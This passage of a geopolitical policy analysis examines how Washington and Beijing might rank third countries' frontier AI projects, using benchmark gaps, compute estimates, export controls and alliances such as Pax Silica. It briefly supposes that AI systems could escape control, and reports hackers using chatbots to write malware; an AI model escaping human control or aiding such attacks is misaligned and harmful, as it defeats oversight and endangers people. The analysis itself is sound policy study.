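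China's own lag behind the United States adds to that. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, and Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a larger gap across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions are private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, so the figure from private tests may be more accurate.

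Adding these together puts France between eight and 15 months behind the American leaders. South Korea is probably further behind, given Solar Pro 4's lower score, but Motif 3 was five points ahead of Solar in August and may have kept some of that lead. The Emirates are probably further behind still, but there is too little evidence to estimate by how much.

Converting points into months adds further error. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the eight-point gap between open and closed models would be seven months, but Epoch's direct comparison of dates gives four. The estimates differ because progress comes in jumps. A follower can look close just before a leader's next release and far behind just after it. Companies also use new models internally before they release them, so every published gap is probably too small.

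### The gap in compute

Similar models can need very different amounts of compute, which limits its use as a measure even though chips are easier to count than abilities. Epoch AI puts the training of Grok 4, by the American company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, an estimate it labels speculative, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, by the Chinese company Moonshot, at 4.2 × 10²⁴. By these estimates, Grok 4 used roughly 120 times as much compute, yet it scored 147 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145. Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months later, which explains part of the difference in compute, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less.

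Motif 3 gives an idea of the scale of AI training in a third country. Its training took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations if it read 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about as many as the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. This estimate follows a common rule of thumb of six operations per token for each parameter in use, and Motif 3 uses 13 billion parameters at a time. The result is less than a fiftieth of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5, which OpenAI released a year earlier. The token count is an assumption, and the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

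A compute ceiling low enough to cover Motif 3 would therefore also cover many Chinese models, while one set at the American frontier would miss every third-party model in the table. Hosted data centres complicate this further, because a gigawatt site could train a far larger model than any the Emirates have built, if whoever controlled it chose to.

### Who would lead on capability alone

France is closest to the frontier in home-built models, followed by South Korea and then probably the Emirates. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by Artificial Analysis, singles out the same three countries after the United States and China. The evidence is too thin to rank Japan, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Russia against one another, but Iran is last.

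Ranking countries by how close their projects are to the frontier almost reverses the usual list of threats. France and South Korea are both American treaty allies, and few people in Washington would call either of them dangerous. If accident risk grows with capability, their projects are also the most likely among third countries to escape control, though American and Chinese companies run greater risks of the same kind. Of the three leaders, only the Emirates have close enough ties to both powers for each to worry about what the other might gain.

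Russia and Iran could be using more capable AI than the ranking suggests. Public tests miss secret military systems, although a training run near the frontier needs so many chips and so much power that it would be hard to hide. Downloading is the more practical concern. Iran has no notable model of its own, but its engineers can download a Chinese model that is perhaps four to ten months behind the American frontier and is more capable than anything France or South Korea has built. Stopping projects that train new models would not prevent Iran from using models that are already available.

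## Gulf, Israeli and Indian projects as seen from Washington and Beijing

On 15 November 2026, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to protect the technology and infrastructure behind their AI. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Washington has therefore put in writing that it counts Emirati, Israeli and Indian AI as part of its own camp. Beijing objects to the camp as a whole, but it has very different relations with each of these countries and with Saudi Arabia, which did not sign.

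### The San Francisco Declaration

The declaration grew out of Pax Silica, a State Department programme to secure the supplies AI needs. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* lists its fields as critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Qatar and the Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counted 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan after a summit in June.

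Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the terms from the State Department's press release. The signatories want to protect "sensitive technologies", meaning goods, software, materials and know-how that could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. They also want to protect "critical infrastructure", which includes ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms. They call for stronger enforcement of national rules against undue access, influence or control, and propose five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of "SI", the American government's term for AI. The terms do not name the hostile actors, but Pajhwok Afghan News' *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, links the agreement to competition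 with China and adds that Pax Silica aims to promote export controls among American allies.

Nearly all the dangers covered by these terms are leakage or disruption by outsiders. The working group on security might one day take up accidents, but the published terms set no limit on how capable a signatory's AI may become. Pax Silica generally leans against such limits. News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026) reports that when India joined, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads the programme, described the partnership as a way to counter efforts that may constrain technological progress. A Pax Silica text on the Lithuanian government's website includes a promise to try to give trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology. If Washington later agreed with Beijing to stop one of these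 partners' projects, it would be taking away what it had offered them.

That would embarrass Washington but probably not bind it. Bean notes that critics find Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, while still considering it the best-placed group of its kind. An Emirati or Indian government that feared a deal between the two great powers would want a firmer promise, because one too weak to restrain Washington would not reassure a partner.

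American officials have also begun to treat cooperation on AI as a choice between two sides. In August, ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reported that the State Department had prepared a letter to the 35 signatories of a June AI statement, as part of a plan to make countries choose between the American coalition and Beijing's competing framework. That framework is probably the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025 and wants to base in Shanghai. *Pax Silica*, by Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, describes the American programme's aim as setting "a political and material perimeter". If Washington judges countries by which side of the perimeter they are on, it will tend to judge their AI projects the same way, even though membership in the coalition has very little to do with whether a country's laboratories can keep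 a system under control.

Beijing replied the day after the signing. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to ideological dividing lines and exclusive groups (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*, 2026). The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily was harsher. Its *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain and warns that by excluding China they will raise costs, slow innovation and lose customers for their own companies.

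Neither response identifies an Emirati, Israeli or Indian project as a danger. Both are good evidence that Beijing dislikes the American coalition, but weak evidence of what it thinks of the members' AI projects. Science and Technology Daily also argues that a few countries cannot define and limit the governance of AI. Chinese officials who took that argument seriously would have trouble defending a target list drawn up by only two countries, although they might ask the United Nations to approve it.

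Saudi Arabia's absence is less significant than it may look. The signing took place at a retreat for Pax Silica's founders, and the signatories were the seven countries that launched the programme and three that joined early in 2026. Pajhwok Afghan News reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably follow within a week, so the first ten did not include all of Washington's friends. Saudi Arabia had already made its own AI agreement with Washington in November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to the White House.

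Saudi Arabia also stays close to China. Shortly before 4 November, Wang Yi met Saudi and Iranian security officials separately in Beijing, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 4, 2026* (2026). Later that month the ministry reported that a Chinese envoy had visited Iran, Oman and Saudi Arabia. It described these contacts as efforts to prevent more fighting in the region. They are not evidence of an understanding about AI, but they suggest that China would be reluctant to antagonise Saudi Arabia by helping to stop a Saudi project.

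### From fear of Huawei to large chip licences

Washington first worried that AI technology in the Gulf would leak to China. G42, the Abu Dhabi company behind the planned gigawatt data centre, used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms and chip company under American sanctions. G42's investment fund also held shares in Chinese technology companies, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the Emirates' national security adviser. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the Gulf states. Three months later Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the department to consider export controls on G42 itself.

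By then G42 was already distancing itself from China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* in December 2023 that the company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. Its fund announced in February 2024 that it had given up its Chinese investments. In April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, with security commitments that the American and Emirati governments supported. Washington had, in effect, used access to American technology to move G42 from Chinese partners to American ones, without asking it to build less capable AI.

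In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy American chips without a national limit. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. All other countries, including the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Israel, India and Singapore, faced a cap. The rule is about as close as Washington has come to publishing a ranking of other countries as owners of AI, although it reflected how far officials trusted them with American chips rather than how dangerous their projects were. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

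| Date | American decision | Quantity | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to the Gulf | No fixed number | Officials review each application |
| January 2025 | Three-tier rule, which the next administration dropped in May | About 50,000 advanced chips per middle-tier country up to 2027 | Higher limits for approved companies and for governments that made security commitments |
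| May 2025 | Preliminary agreement with the Emirates | Up to 500,000 chips a year, according to Reuters | A fifth for G42, the rest for American companies operating there |
| November 2025 | Approval of exports to G42 and Humain | The equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for each company | Security and reporting requirements |
| November 2026 | Rule on remote access | No fixed number | Licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies |

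The approvals of November 2025 were much smaller than the figure in the preliminary agreement, but large enough that a shortage of compute would no longer keep an Emirati project away from the frontier. A GB300 chip can perform roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use in training. If G42 ran 35,000 of them for 90 days at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations. That is more than half of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 and over 200 times the rough figure for South Korea's Motif 3. G42 would need more than chips to train a good model, and it would want to use many of these chips to serve customers.

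Washington could have had several reasons for this change. G42's break with Huawei made leakage less likely. The sales were worth billions of dollars to American companies, and the Emirates also promised to invest in American data centres. Officials who favoured the exports, including David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that refusing them would drive the Gulf states to Huawei. By this argument, a large project running on American chips is safer for the United States than a smaller one running on Chinese chips. Beijing could reason the same way about Chinese chips, and the two governments would then compete to supply a project that they might otherwise have agreed to limit.

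The exports do not fit well with Kroenig's finding that powerful states oppose nuclear weapons even in friendly countries where they could use force. The United States has air bases in the Emirates and Qatar, yet it is helping both get advanced AI. Perhaps officials do not think any Gulf system will soon limit what American forces can do. They may also feel safe because American companies would run so much of the equipment, an arrangement that would have been harder to make for a friendly country's nuclear arsenal.

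The fear of leakage has since moved from the chips to the people who use them over the internet. A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time in a data centre abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the American rule that addresses this. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

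The rule could set Chinese developers back considerably. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). People close to a company have some reason to exaggerate the harm from a rule it opposes, but losing access would almost certainly slow Moonshot's releases.

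Gulf operators now need Washington's permission to use American chips to sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Washington therefore has less reason to fear the sites that comply, and Beijing has less reason to want them because Chinese companies can no longer use them freely.

### What China wants in the Gulf

Chinese companies already supply a good deal of the Gulf's AI. Huawei opened a group of cloud data centres in Riyadh in 2023. Alibaba has a cloud joint venture in Saudi Arabia and data centres in Dubai. In February 2025 Amin Nasser, the head of the Saudi oil company Aramco, said the company was running the Chinese model DeepSeek in its own data centres and the model was making a big difference. MBZUAI built the first K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen. Gulf customers seem to choose Chinese models because they are good, cheap and downloadable, and none of these choices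 required an alliance with Beijing.

Huawei has had difficulty selling advanced AI chips in the Gulf. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the company was offering small numbers of its Ascend chips in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia and had found little interest. Two months earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned companies that they risked breaking American export rules by using Ascend chips. A Gulf company that depends on Nvidia has to weigh any order from Huawei against the risk of losing its American supply.

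Beijing also wants the region to stay calm. On 4 November Mao Ning linked stability in the Gulf to international energy supply, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry. China buys much of its oil there, so it would be reluctant to help sabotage a Gulf power station, even one that supplied a data centre full of American machines.

The American machines in Abu Dhabi could still worry Chinese officials, because the campus would add to the computing power of American companies, which the US government might call on in a crisis. A gigawatt of computing in Abu Dhabi is no more dangerous to China than a gigawatt in Texas if the same companies run it. Chinese officials' public complaints have been about being shut out, so any fear of American computing in the Gulf is inferred from China's interests.

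### How one data centre could alarm both powers

Washington and Beijing would probably care more about who controls the Abu Dhabi campus than about its size. The table lists what each would probably worry about most under three possible arrangements for control. It omits accidents, which would threaten both in every case.

| Arrangement | Washington's likely worry | Beijing's likely worry |
|---|---|---|
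| American companies run the site and turn Chinese customers away | Theft of models, or seizure of the site in a crisis | More computing power for the United States and less business for Chinese companies |
| An Emirati company runs American chips and serves Chinese customers | Chinese laboratories training models there | Dependence on machines that Washington can cut off |
| An Emirati company runs Huawei chips | Chinese access to whatever the site produces, and lost influence over the Emirates | Little, as long as the Emirates stay friendly |

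Washington and Beijing could both consider the same data centre dangerous and still have no common plan for it. When an Emirati company serves Chinese customers on American chips, both governments have a reason for concern, but each would find it easier to push the other out than to agree to close the site. Washington can refuse a licence for the chips, and Beijing can offer Huawei chips instead. Either step would reassure one government and alarm the other. Agreement would be easier if both feared what the AI itself might do, because then changing the supplier or customers would not reassure either of them.

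Washington and Beijing would differ most clearly if a Gulf state turned to Chinese chips. Washington would expect technology to leak and would probably threaten to stop its exports, much as it pressed G42 over Huawei. Beijing would have less reason to object, since it would gain a customer and some control over spare parts and future supplies. Saudi Arabia seems a little more likely than the Emirates to mix suppliers, because Aramco openly uses DeepSeek, but Humain's plans depend on Nvidia and switching would be expensive.

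Washington's view of the Gulf projects could also worsen without Chinese involvement. If G42 used its own share of the chips to train a frontier model that no American company controlled, American officials would have to decide how much they trusted the Emirates with it. Beijing's view would worsen if the US military began to use Gulf data centres for its own work.

### Israel

Israel is a founding member of Pax Silica, and American companies are deeply involved in its technology industry. Nvidia has one of its largest research centres there, and Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government under a 2021 contract. When the Commerce Department extended its licence requirement for AI chips to the Gulf in 2023, it left Israel out. The Biden administration treated Israel less generously in its three-tier rule of January 2025, but Washington has no obvious reason to think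 Israel would use AI against the United States.

Washington's older concern about Israel, as in the Gulf, is that technology will leak to China. In 2000 it made Israel cancel the sale of an airborne radar system to China, and five years later it objected when Israel serviced attack drones it had already sold to China. These cases show that Washington will act against a particular Israeli project even though it protects Israel. In both, though, it wanted to keep the technology from China and did not mind Israel having it. Beijing was the buyer, so it could not have joined Washington in policing the deals.

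American and Israeli military AI are also hard to separate. The *AI Action Summit* page of Access Now, a digital rights campaign group, cites an NBC investigation into attacks on Iran. According to NBC, Anthropic's Claude and the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to analyse intelligence and find targets, were helping to support the American and Israeli attacks. Access Now opposes these uses, but an official in Washington who supported the attacks would see the systems as an advantage and would be unlikely to ask Beijing to help limit them.

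So far Microsoft has restrained an Israeli military project more visibly than the US government has. In September 2025 it cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry after *The Guardian* reported that Israel was using them to store and search Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft could do this because the project ran on its machines. The case suggests that an American supplier can sometimes limit a project it hosts without a raid or a treaty, though this project had nothing to do with superintelligence.

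China agreed an innovation partnership with Israel in 2017, and a Chinese company has operated a port in Haifa since 2021. But China also buys most of the oil that Iran exports, and in June 2025 Foreign Minister Wang Yi condemned Israel's attack on Iran as a violation of Iran's sovereignty. China's sympathy with Iran gives it a reason to dislike Israeli military AI, even though Israel is unlikely to use it against China.

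Chinese statements on military AI have mostly been general. In a December 2021 position paper, Beijing urged countries, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It could apply that principle to Israel, but equally to the United States or its own army. No prominent Chinese statement treats Israel's military AI as a danger to China, and Beijing's criticism of Israeli air strikes does not amount to one.

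Safe Superintelligence shows how hard it could be to decide which projects are Israeli. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in 2024 solely to build a safe superintelligence, with offices in California and Tel Aviv. Washington would probably call it American. Beijing could point to the engineers in Tel Aviv if it wanted Israel on a target list, or to the American headquarters if it wanted to complain that Americans were exempting themselves.

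A transfer of advanced models or chip designs to China would do most to turn Washington against an Israeli project, judging by its reaction to Israel's arms sales to China in 2000 and 2005. Beijing would take more notice if Israeli systems killed Chinese workers in Iran or damaged China's oil supply. It might become more tolerant if Israel resumed selling it advanced technology, but those sales would alarm Washington.

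### India

India has a long disputed border with China, and fighting there in 2020 killed 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers. Kaplow and Kroenig found that countries tended to oppose a nuclear programme more strongly if they shared a border with the state pursuing it or were able to invade it. Both findings suggest that Beijing has more reason to oppose a powerful Indian AI project than an Emirati or Israeli one. Beijing also has more reason to be careful, because India has nuclear weapons.

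China's public comments show little sign of this so far. In responding to the San Francisco Declaration, Mao Ning and Science and Technology Daily criticised the American-led group without singling out India, one of its nine other members. Beijing may consider Indian models too weak to worry about. It may also want to protect the improvement in relations since October 2024, when the two countries agreed on border patrols, or to avoid pushing India further towards Washington. Its silence about India is consistent with all three explanations.

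American-run data centres in India could change Beijing's assessment of the country sooner than Indian models do. In October 2025 Google announced that it would invest $15 billion over five years in a gigawatt-scale AI centre at Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. Like the Abu Dhabi campus, it would put a great deal of American computing power in a third country, but India, unlike the Emirates, has an army facing China's. If Indian forces could use such a centre in a border crisis, Chinese planners would have to treat it as part of India's military strength, even if an American company owned it.

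Washington wants a stronger India as a counterweight to China, but the partnership has been uneven. In August 2025 Trump raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 per cent, partly because India was buying Russian oil. Six months later India signed the Pax Silica declaration in New Delhi. Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026) reported that Helberg rejected "weaponised dependency" at the signing. He presumably meant dependence on China, but an Indian official could easily have thought of the United States as well, because of the tariffs or the American limits on chips.

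According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the popular press in India presented the programme mainly as a semiconductor agreement, while others there called it a club whose members could control the chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The State Department has consistently described it as more about AI than semiconductors. If India joined mainly to attract chip factories, its signature is weaker evidence that it would follow Washington's judgment about which AI projects are dangerous.

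India's government wants to depend on neither power. It subsidises computing for Indian developers and has paid for home-built models, including those of Sarvam AI. In January 2025 its finance ministry told staff not to use AI tools such as America's ChatGPT and China's DeepSeek on office devices. In the same week the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek on its own servers. So foreign AI was acceptable if it ran on machines that India controlled. But most of the chips in those machines come from American companies, so India has not yet achieved the independence from Washington that it wants.

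Washington would probably reconsider its view of India's AI projects if India shared advanced models with Russia, its long-standing arms supplier, or let Chinese laboratories train in Indian data centres. The remote-access rule already gives American officials a way to respond to Chinese customers. Beijing would be more alarmed by a new border war, or by signs that the United States was giving India its best systems for military planning. It might be less worried if India kept American forces out of its data centres and offered some way to verify this.

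An Indian project near the frontier of AI capability would be especially hard for the two powers to judge together. Beijing's border dispute with India would give it a reason to stop the project even if the project were safe. Washington would suspect Beijing of using safety as an excuse to weaken a rival, and might do so even if the Chinese evidence of an accident risk was sound. To be convinced of the risk, American officials would probably need evidence from India itself or from their own tests of the system.

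## Russian and Iranian projects as seen from Washington and Beijing

Washington treats Russia and Iran as adversaries, while Beijing treats both as partners. Neither Russia nor Iran has AI near the frontier, so a dispute over their projects would be mostly about who owns them. Washington would probably want both on a target list. Beijing might give up an Iranian project for fairly little in return, but it has promised Moscow not to use the kind of pressure that joint policing would require.

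### American controls on Russia and their enforcement

The United States has restricted Russia's access to AI hardware since the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Exporters need a licence to send semiconductors to Russia, and the Commerce Department refuses almost every application. The rule also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. In April 2022 the Treasury froze the American assets of Sber, the bank behind the GigaChat models, and barred Americans from dealing with it.

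Russia can't make replacements for these chips. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2025), Russia's few manufacturers had mastered only 65-nanometre production and hoped to mass-produce 28-nanometre chips by 2030. Smaller numbers mark newer generations of chipmaking, and leading factories introduced the 65-nanometre generation around 2006. A Russian laboratory that wants thousands of modern AI chips has to smuggle them, buy Chinese ones or rent computing power abroad.

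Much of the smuggling appears to go through China. In February 2026 Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) pointed to more than 130 companies in mainland China and Hong Kong that reportedly advertised restricted chips for immediate sale to Russia. Several had sent restricted components to Russia. But the restrictions also cover ordinary chips used in missiles and drones, so the advertisements are weak evidence that Russia is getting enough AI chips to train a large model.

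American policy towards Russia softened during the winter and spring of 2026, at least on sanctions and oil. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on several companies that had sold sanctioned equipment to Russia, including to its arms industry. One was a Cyprus-based subsidiary of a Moscow investment firm (Vakulyuk, 2025, *US Treasury Department lifts sanctions on several companies*). According to The Daily Beast, the Treasury also lifted sanctions on Frederic Pierre Villa, an Italian-Swiss executive whom it had linked to a search for sensitive Western technology for Russian soldiers and intelligence services.

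The US removed more names from its sanctions list on 20 March 2026, including two Russian citizens, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US lifts sanctions on Russian nationals, Russia-linked entities*. The administration had also eased limits on Russian oil because the war with Iran had driven up prices. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the oil measure was temporary and covered only cargoes already in transit, according to the German broadcaster DW.

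Enforcement had been weakening since 2025. That year, the minority staffs of the Senate Banking and Foreign Relations Committees complained of a "pattern of inaction" on sanctions and export controls. Defense One (2026) reported that federal hiring limits extended to the Treasury offices that monitor sanctions and that, according to Senate Democrats, those offices could not replace staff as quickly as they left. The Democrats had a political reason to criticise the administration, but the delistings are not in dispute.

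None of these steps lifted the chip controls, but they suggest that officials in Washington did not see Russian AI as an urgent danger. A government that did would probably have begun with the dealers who supply the chips. The oil and gas results of November's three-way summit are also consistent with Washington seeking business with Moscow.

### What American intelligence agencies think of Russian AI

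American intelligence agencies seem more worried about how Russia uses AI than about the models it builds. In its 2025 assessment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence described Russia's AI applications as "nascent" and pointed to deepfakes and anti-drone equipment. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), which compares three years of these assessments, found that in 2025 the office was more concerned about Russia's battlefield AI than about its deepfakes.

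In its March assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the most capable competitor in AI and did not mention Russia in the section on AI. The omission may partly reflect a change of format. Russia Matters' *US Intel on Russia* notes that the new edition replaced separate chapters on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea with regional ones, and it concludes that Russia received less attention overall.

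Adams, director of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, gave Congress a more specific warning in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Posture Hearing*. He said Russian hackers were adding large language models to their offensive operations, and he expected this to help them automate attacks on American networks. As with Iran, stopping Russia from training its own models would not prevent this.

Using force to stop a Russian project would be very dangerous. Adams estimates that Russia has about 2,600 strategic and 2,000 shorter-range nuclear warheads, and the U.S. Intelligence Community considers an escalating conflict the most dangerous threat Russia poses. Washington would have to rely on covert sabotage or cutting off supplies. Many of those supplies come through China, so Beijing could do more than Washington to slow a Russian project without attacking it.

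### What China and Russia have agreed on AI

Moscow has been looking to China for help with AI since at least January 2025, when Putin told the government and Sber to work with China on it. A month later Sber announced plans for joint research with Chinese scientists. Russian companies can also build on downloadable Chinese models without an agreement, as Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, did in 2025 when it used Alibaba's Qwen as the starting point for one of its own models.

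The two governments set out more detailed plans in October 2026, when Premier Li Qiang met Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin in St Petersburg. China Daily's *China, Russia eye ties in AI, other frontier sectors* (2026) presented AI as one of the frontier areas in which the two countries would seek new growth. Xinhua's *中俄总理第三十一次定期会晤联合公报* (2026), the joint communiqué, includes:

- an expert committee on AI cooperation
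- joint research projects and a programme to train engineers and scholars together
- an academic conference in China in 2027
- visits by Russian officials to learn from China's experience with civilian AI, starting in 2027
- a pilot project in federated learning for industry, environmental protection and medicine.

In *federated learning*, each institution trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and passes on only the changes to the model. The method lets the two governments work together without giving each other much raw data. Its use here doesn't necessarily mean they distrust each other, since hospitals also use it to protect patients' privacy.

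The AI clauses do not promise Russia any chips. Chinese laboratories are short of advanced chips, and a Chinese company that openly supplied a Russian AI cluster would risk American sanctions. The communiqué describes the sort of help a university or ministry can give, which is far less than Russia would need to reach the frontier.

Their wider initiatives are even looser. In July 2026 Russia, China and more than 25 other countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Sputnik's *Russia, China, 25 More States Sign Agreement to Create World AI Cooperation* (2026). BRICS, a group of emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, adopted a statement on AI governance in July 2025 that favoured a central role for the United Nations. BRICS could hardly become an AI alliance against Washington, because its members include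 India and the United Arab Emirates, which both later signed the San Francisco Declaration.

Two passages in the communiqué would make it awkward for China to help stop a Russian project. Russia and China agree that each will regulate AI under its own laws, with respect for national sovereignty. They also reaffirm their 2001 friendship treaty, which Xi and Putin agreed in May to extend. As Xinhua's text summarises it, the treaty commits them not to use force or economic pressure against each other. Beijing could still quietly tell its dealers to stop selling chips, but if it publicly put a Russian laboratory on a target list, it would break a promise it had renewed the same year.

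### Why Beijing might not want a powerful Russian system

China and Russia share a border of about 4,200 kilometres, and Chinese and Soviet soldiers fought over part of it in 1969. That August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites. In 1963 the Kennedy administration had sounded out Moscow about joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, without success. When two stronger powers discuss stopping a third country's weapon, Chinese officials can therefore recall that China was once the third country and Moscow one of the two powers.

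Russia and China agreed on the last stretch of their border in 2008, and the communiqué repeats that neither country has territorial claims on the other. But Adams reports that Moscow is still wary of China's ambitions in the Arctic and probably reluctant to allow a Chinese military presence there, though he expects Moscow to make grudging concessions because it depends on Chinese money and technology.

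Beijing's best reason to dislike a powerful Russian AI system is that it would make Russia less dependent on China. That dependence gives Beijing cheap energy and influence, and the U.S. Intelligence Community expects sanctions to deepen it. Russia might also share the technology with India, China's rival.

Kroenig's theory implies the opposite, because Russia's nuclear weapons already rule out a Chinese invasion, so Beijing would not lose that option if Russia also acquired powerful AI. But a Russian system that was good at cyberattacks or escaped control would still threaten China. Beijing would probably accept a modest Russian project that relied on Chinese models, but would probably become uneasy if Russia approached the frontier on its own. This is an inference from China's interests, since Chinese officials have made no prominent public complaint about Russian AI.

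Washington's and Beijing's views of Russia could even reverse. American intelligence agencies think a lasting settlement in Ukraine might allow better relations between Washington and Moscow. If relations improved, Washington would have less reason to fear a Russian AI project and Beijing would have more, because the project might strengthen a country that was moving closer to the United States.

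### Iran's plans and the damage from two wars

Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, ordered a national push on AI in 2021. *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, published by the American security company Recorded Future, describes the resulting strategy as an attempt to expand research at home, depend less on foreigners and make Iran a regional technological power. In March 2025 the government presented a prototype of a national AI platform based on open-source software.

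Sanctions have severely hindered these plans, according to Recorded Future. The United States has banned most trade with Iran since 1995, and its export rules also cover many foreign-made chips. Chinese companies have sometimes supplied Iran anyway. ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, pleaded guilty in an American court in 2017 to illegally shipping American equipment there. In 2022 Washington restricted exports to Tiandy, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, for helping Iran's Revolutionary Guards obtain American goods. There is no similarly well-documented case of a Chinese company selling Iran a large cluster of AI chips.

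Iran then fought two wars in less than a year. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites for 12 days and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign, which killed Khamenei on its first day. A science ministry official estimated the damage to 44 scientific and higher education centres at about $1.9 billion, according to Press TV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026).

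Press TV's *‘Stronger than before’* (2026) reported that a laser institute in Tehran had resumed work within days of a strike on 3 April. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which has reason to emphasise both the harm done by its enemies and its own resilience. The figures also cover all of science, so they give little idea of what happened to AI research. Damage to Iran's own data centres is even harder to establish, partly because the government shut down the internet for long periods.

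The best-documented data-centre losses were on the other side. In September Amazon said that Iranian strikes had destroyed its cloud infrastructure in Bahrain and the Emirates, according to a report cited in Press TV's *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026). The CNN article *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), carried by Egypt Independent, describes the danger to data centres as part of a wider Iranian strategy of answering military force with economic pain. Iran can evidently set back other countries' AI even though it has little of its own.

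### Why a weak Iranian project could still rank high

Recorded Future concludes that AI made Iran's hacking and propaganda faster and cheaper during the 2026 conflict without changing its basic methods, and that nobody has independently confirmed Iran's use of AI on the battlefield. Much of the AI was American. One Iranian group used Google's Gemini to write malware and invent convincing false identities, and another used ChatGPT to research industrial control equipment.

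Washington would still rank an Iranian project high because it is so sure of Iran's hostility. In the threat formula, *h*, the probability of hostile use, is close to one, so even a small capability counts almost in full. American agencies expect Tehran, if the regime survives, to seek revenge for Khamenei's death. In March Iranian hackers erased data at an American medical technology company, in what Adams calls Iran's first destructive cyberattack on an American company since 2014. With a slightly better model, the same hackers could carry out more such attacks.

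Israel has even more reason to act early, since it is small and within range of Iranian missiles. The U.S. Intelligence Community expects Israel to use "all available means" to stop Iran from rebuilding the capabilities it lost in the two wars. Kaplow's figures on armed conflict and nuclear programmes suggest the same. Iran also has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Washington and Israel could therefore treat a weak Iranian project more harshly than a much stronger Russian one.

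Beijing has no comparable quarrel with Tehran. The two countries share no border, Iran relies on Chinese customers for its income, and China has far better models than Iran could build soon. For these reasons, Beijing would rank the danger from Iran's AI projects as low even if it had no wish to protect Iran.

Iran's behaviour in the Gulf could change Beijing's mind. Adams reports that Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz from the start of the 2026 campaign by attacking and threatening ships, which put China's Gulf oil supply at risk. If Iran used AI to make its drones or mines more effective, Chinese refineries would be among the businesses harmed. But Beijing would then be objecting to Iran's weapons and tactics, and it could ask Tehran to leave shipping alone without asking it to give up AI.

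### How much China gives up for its partners

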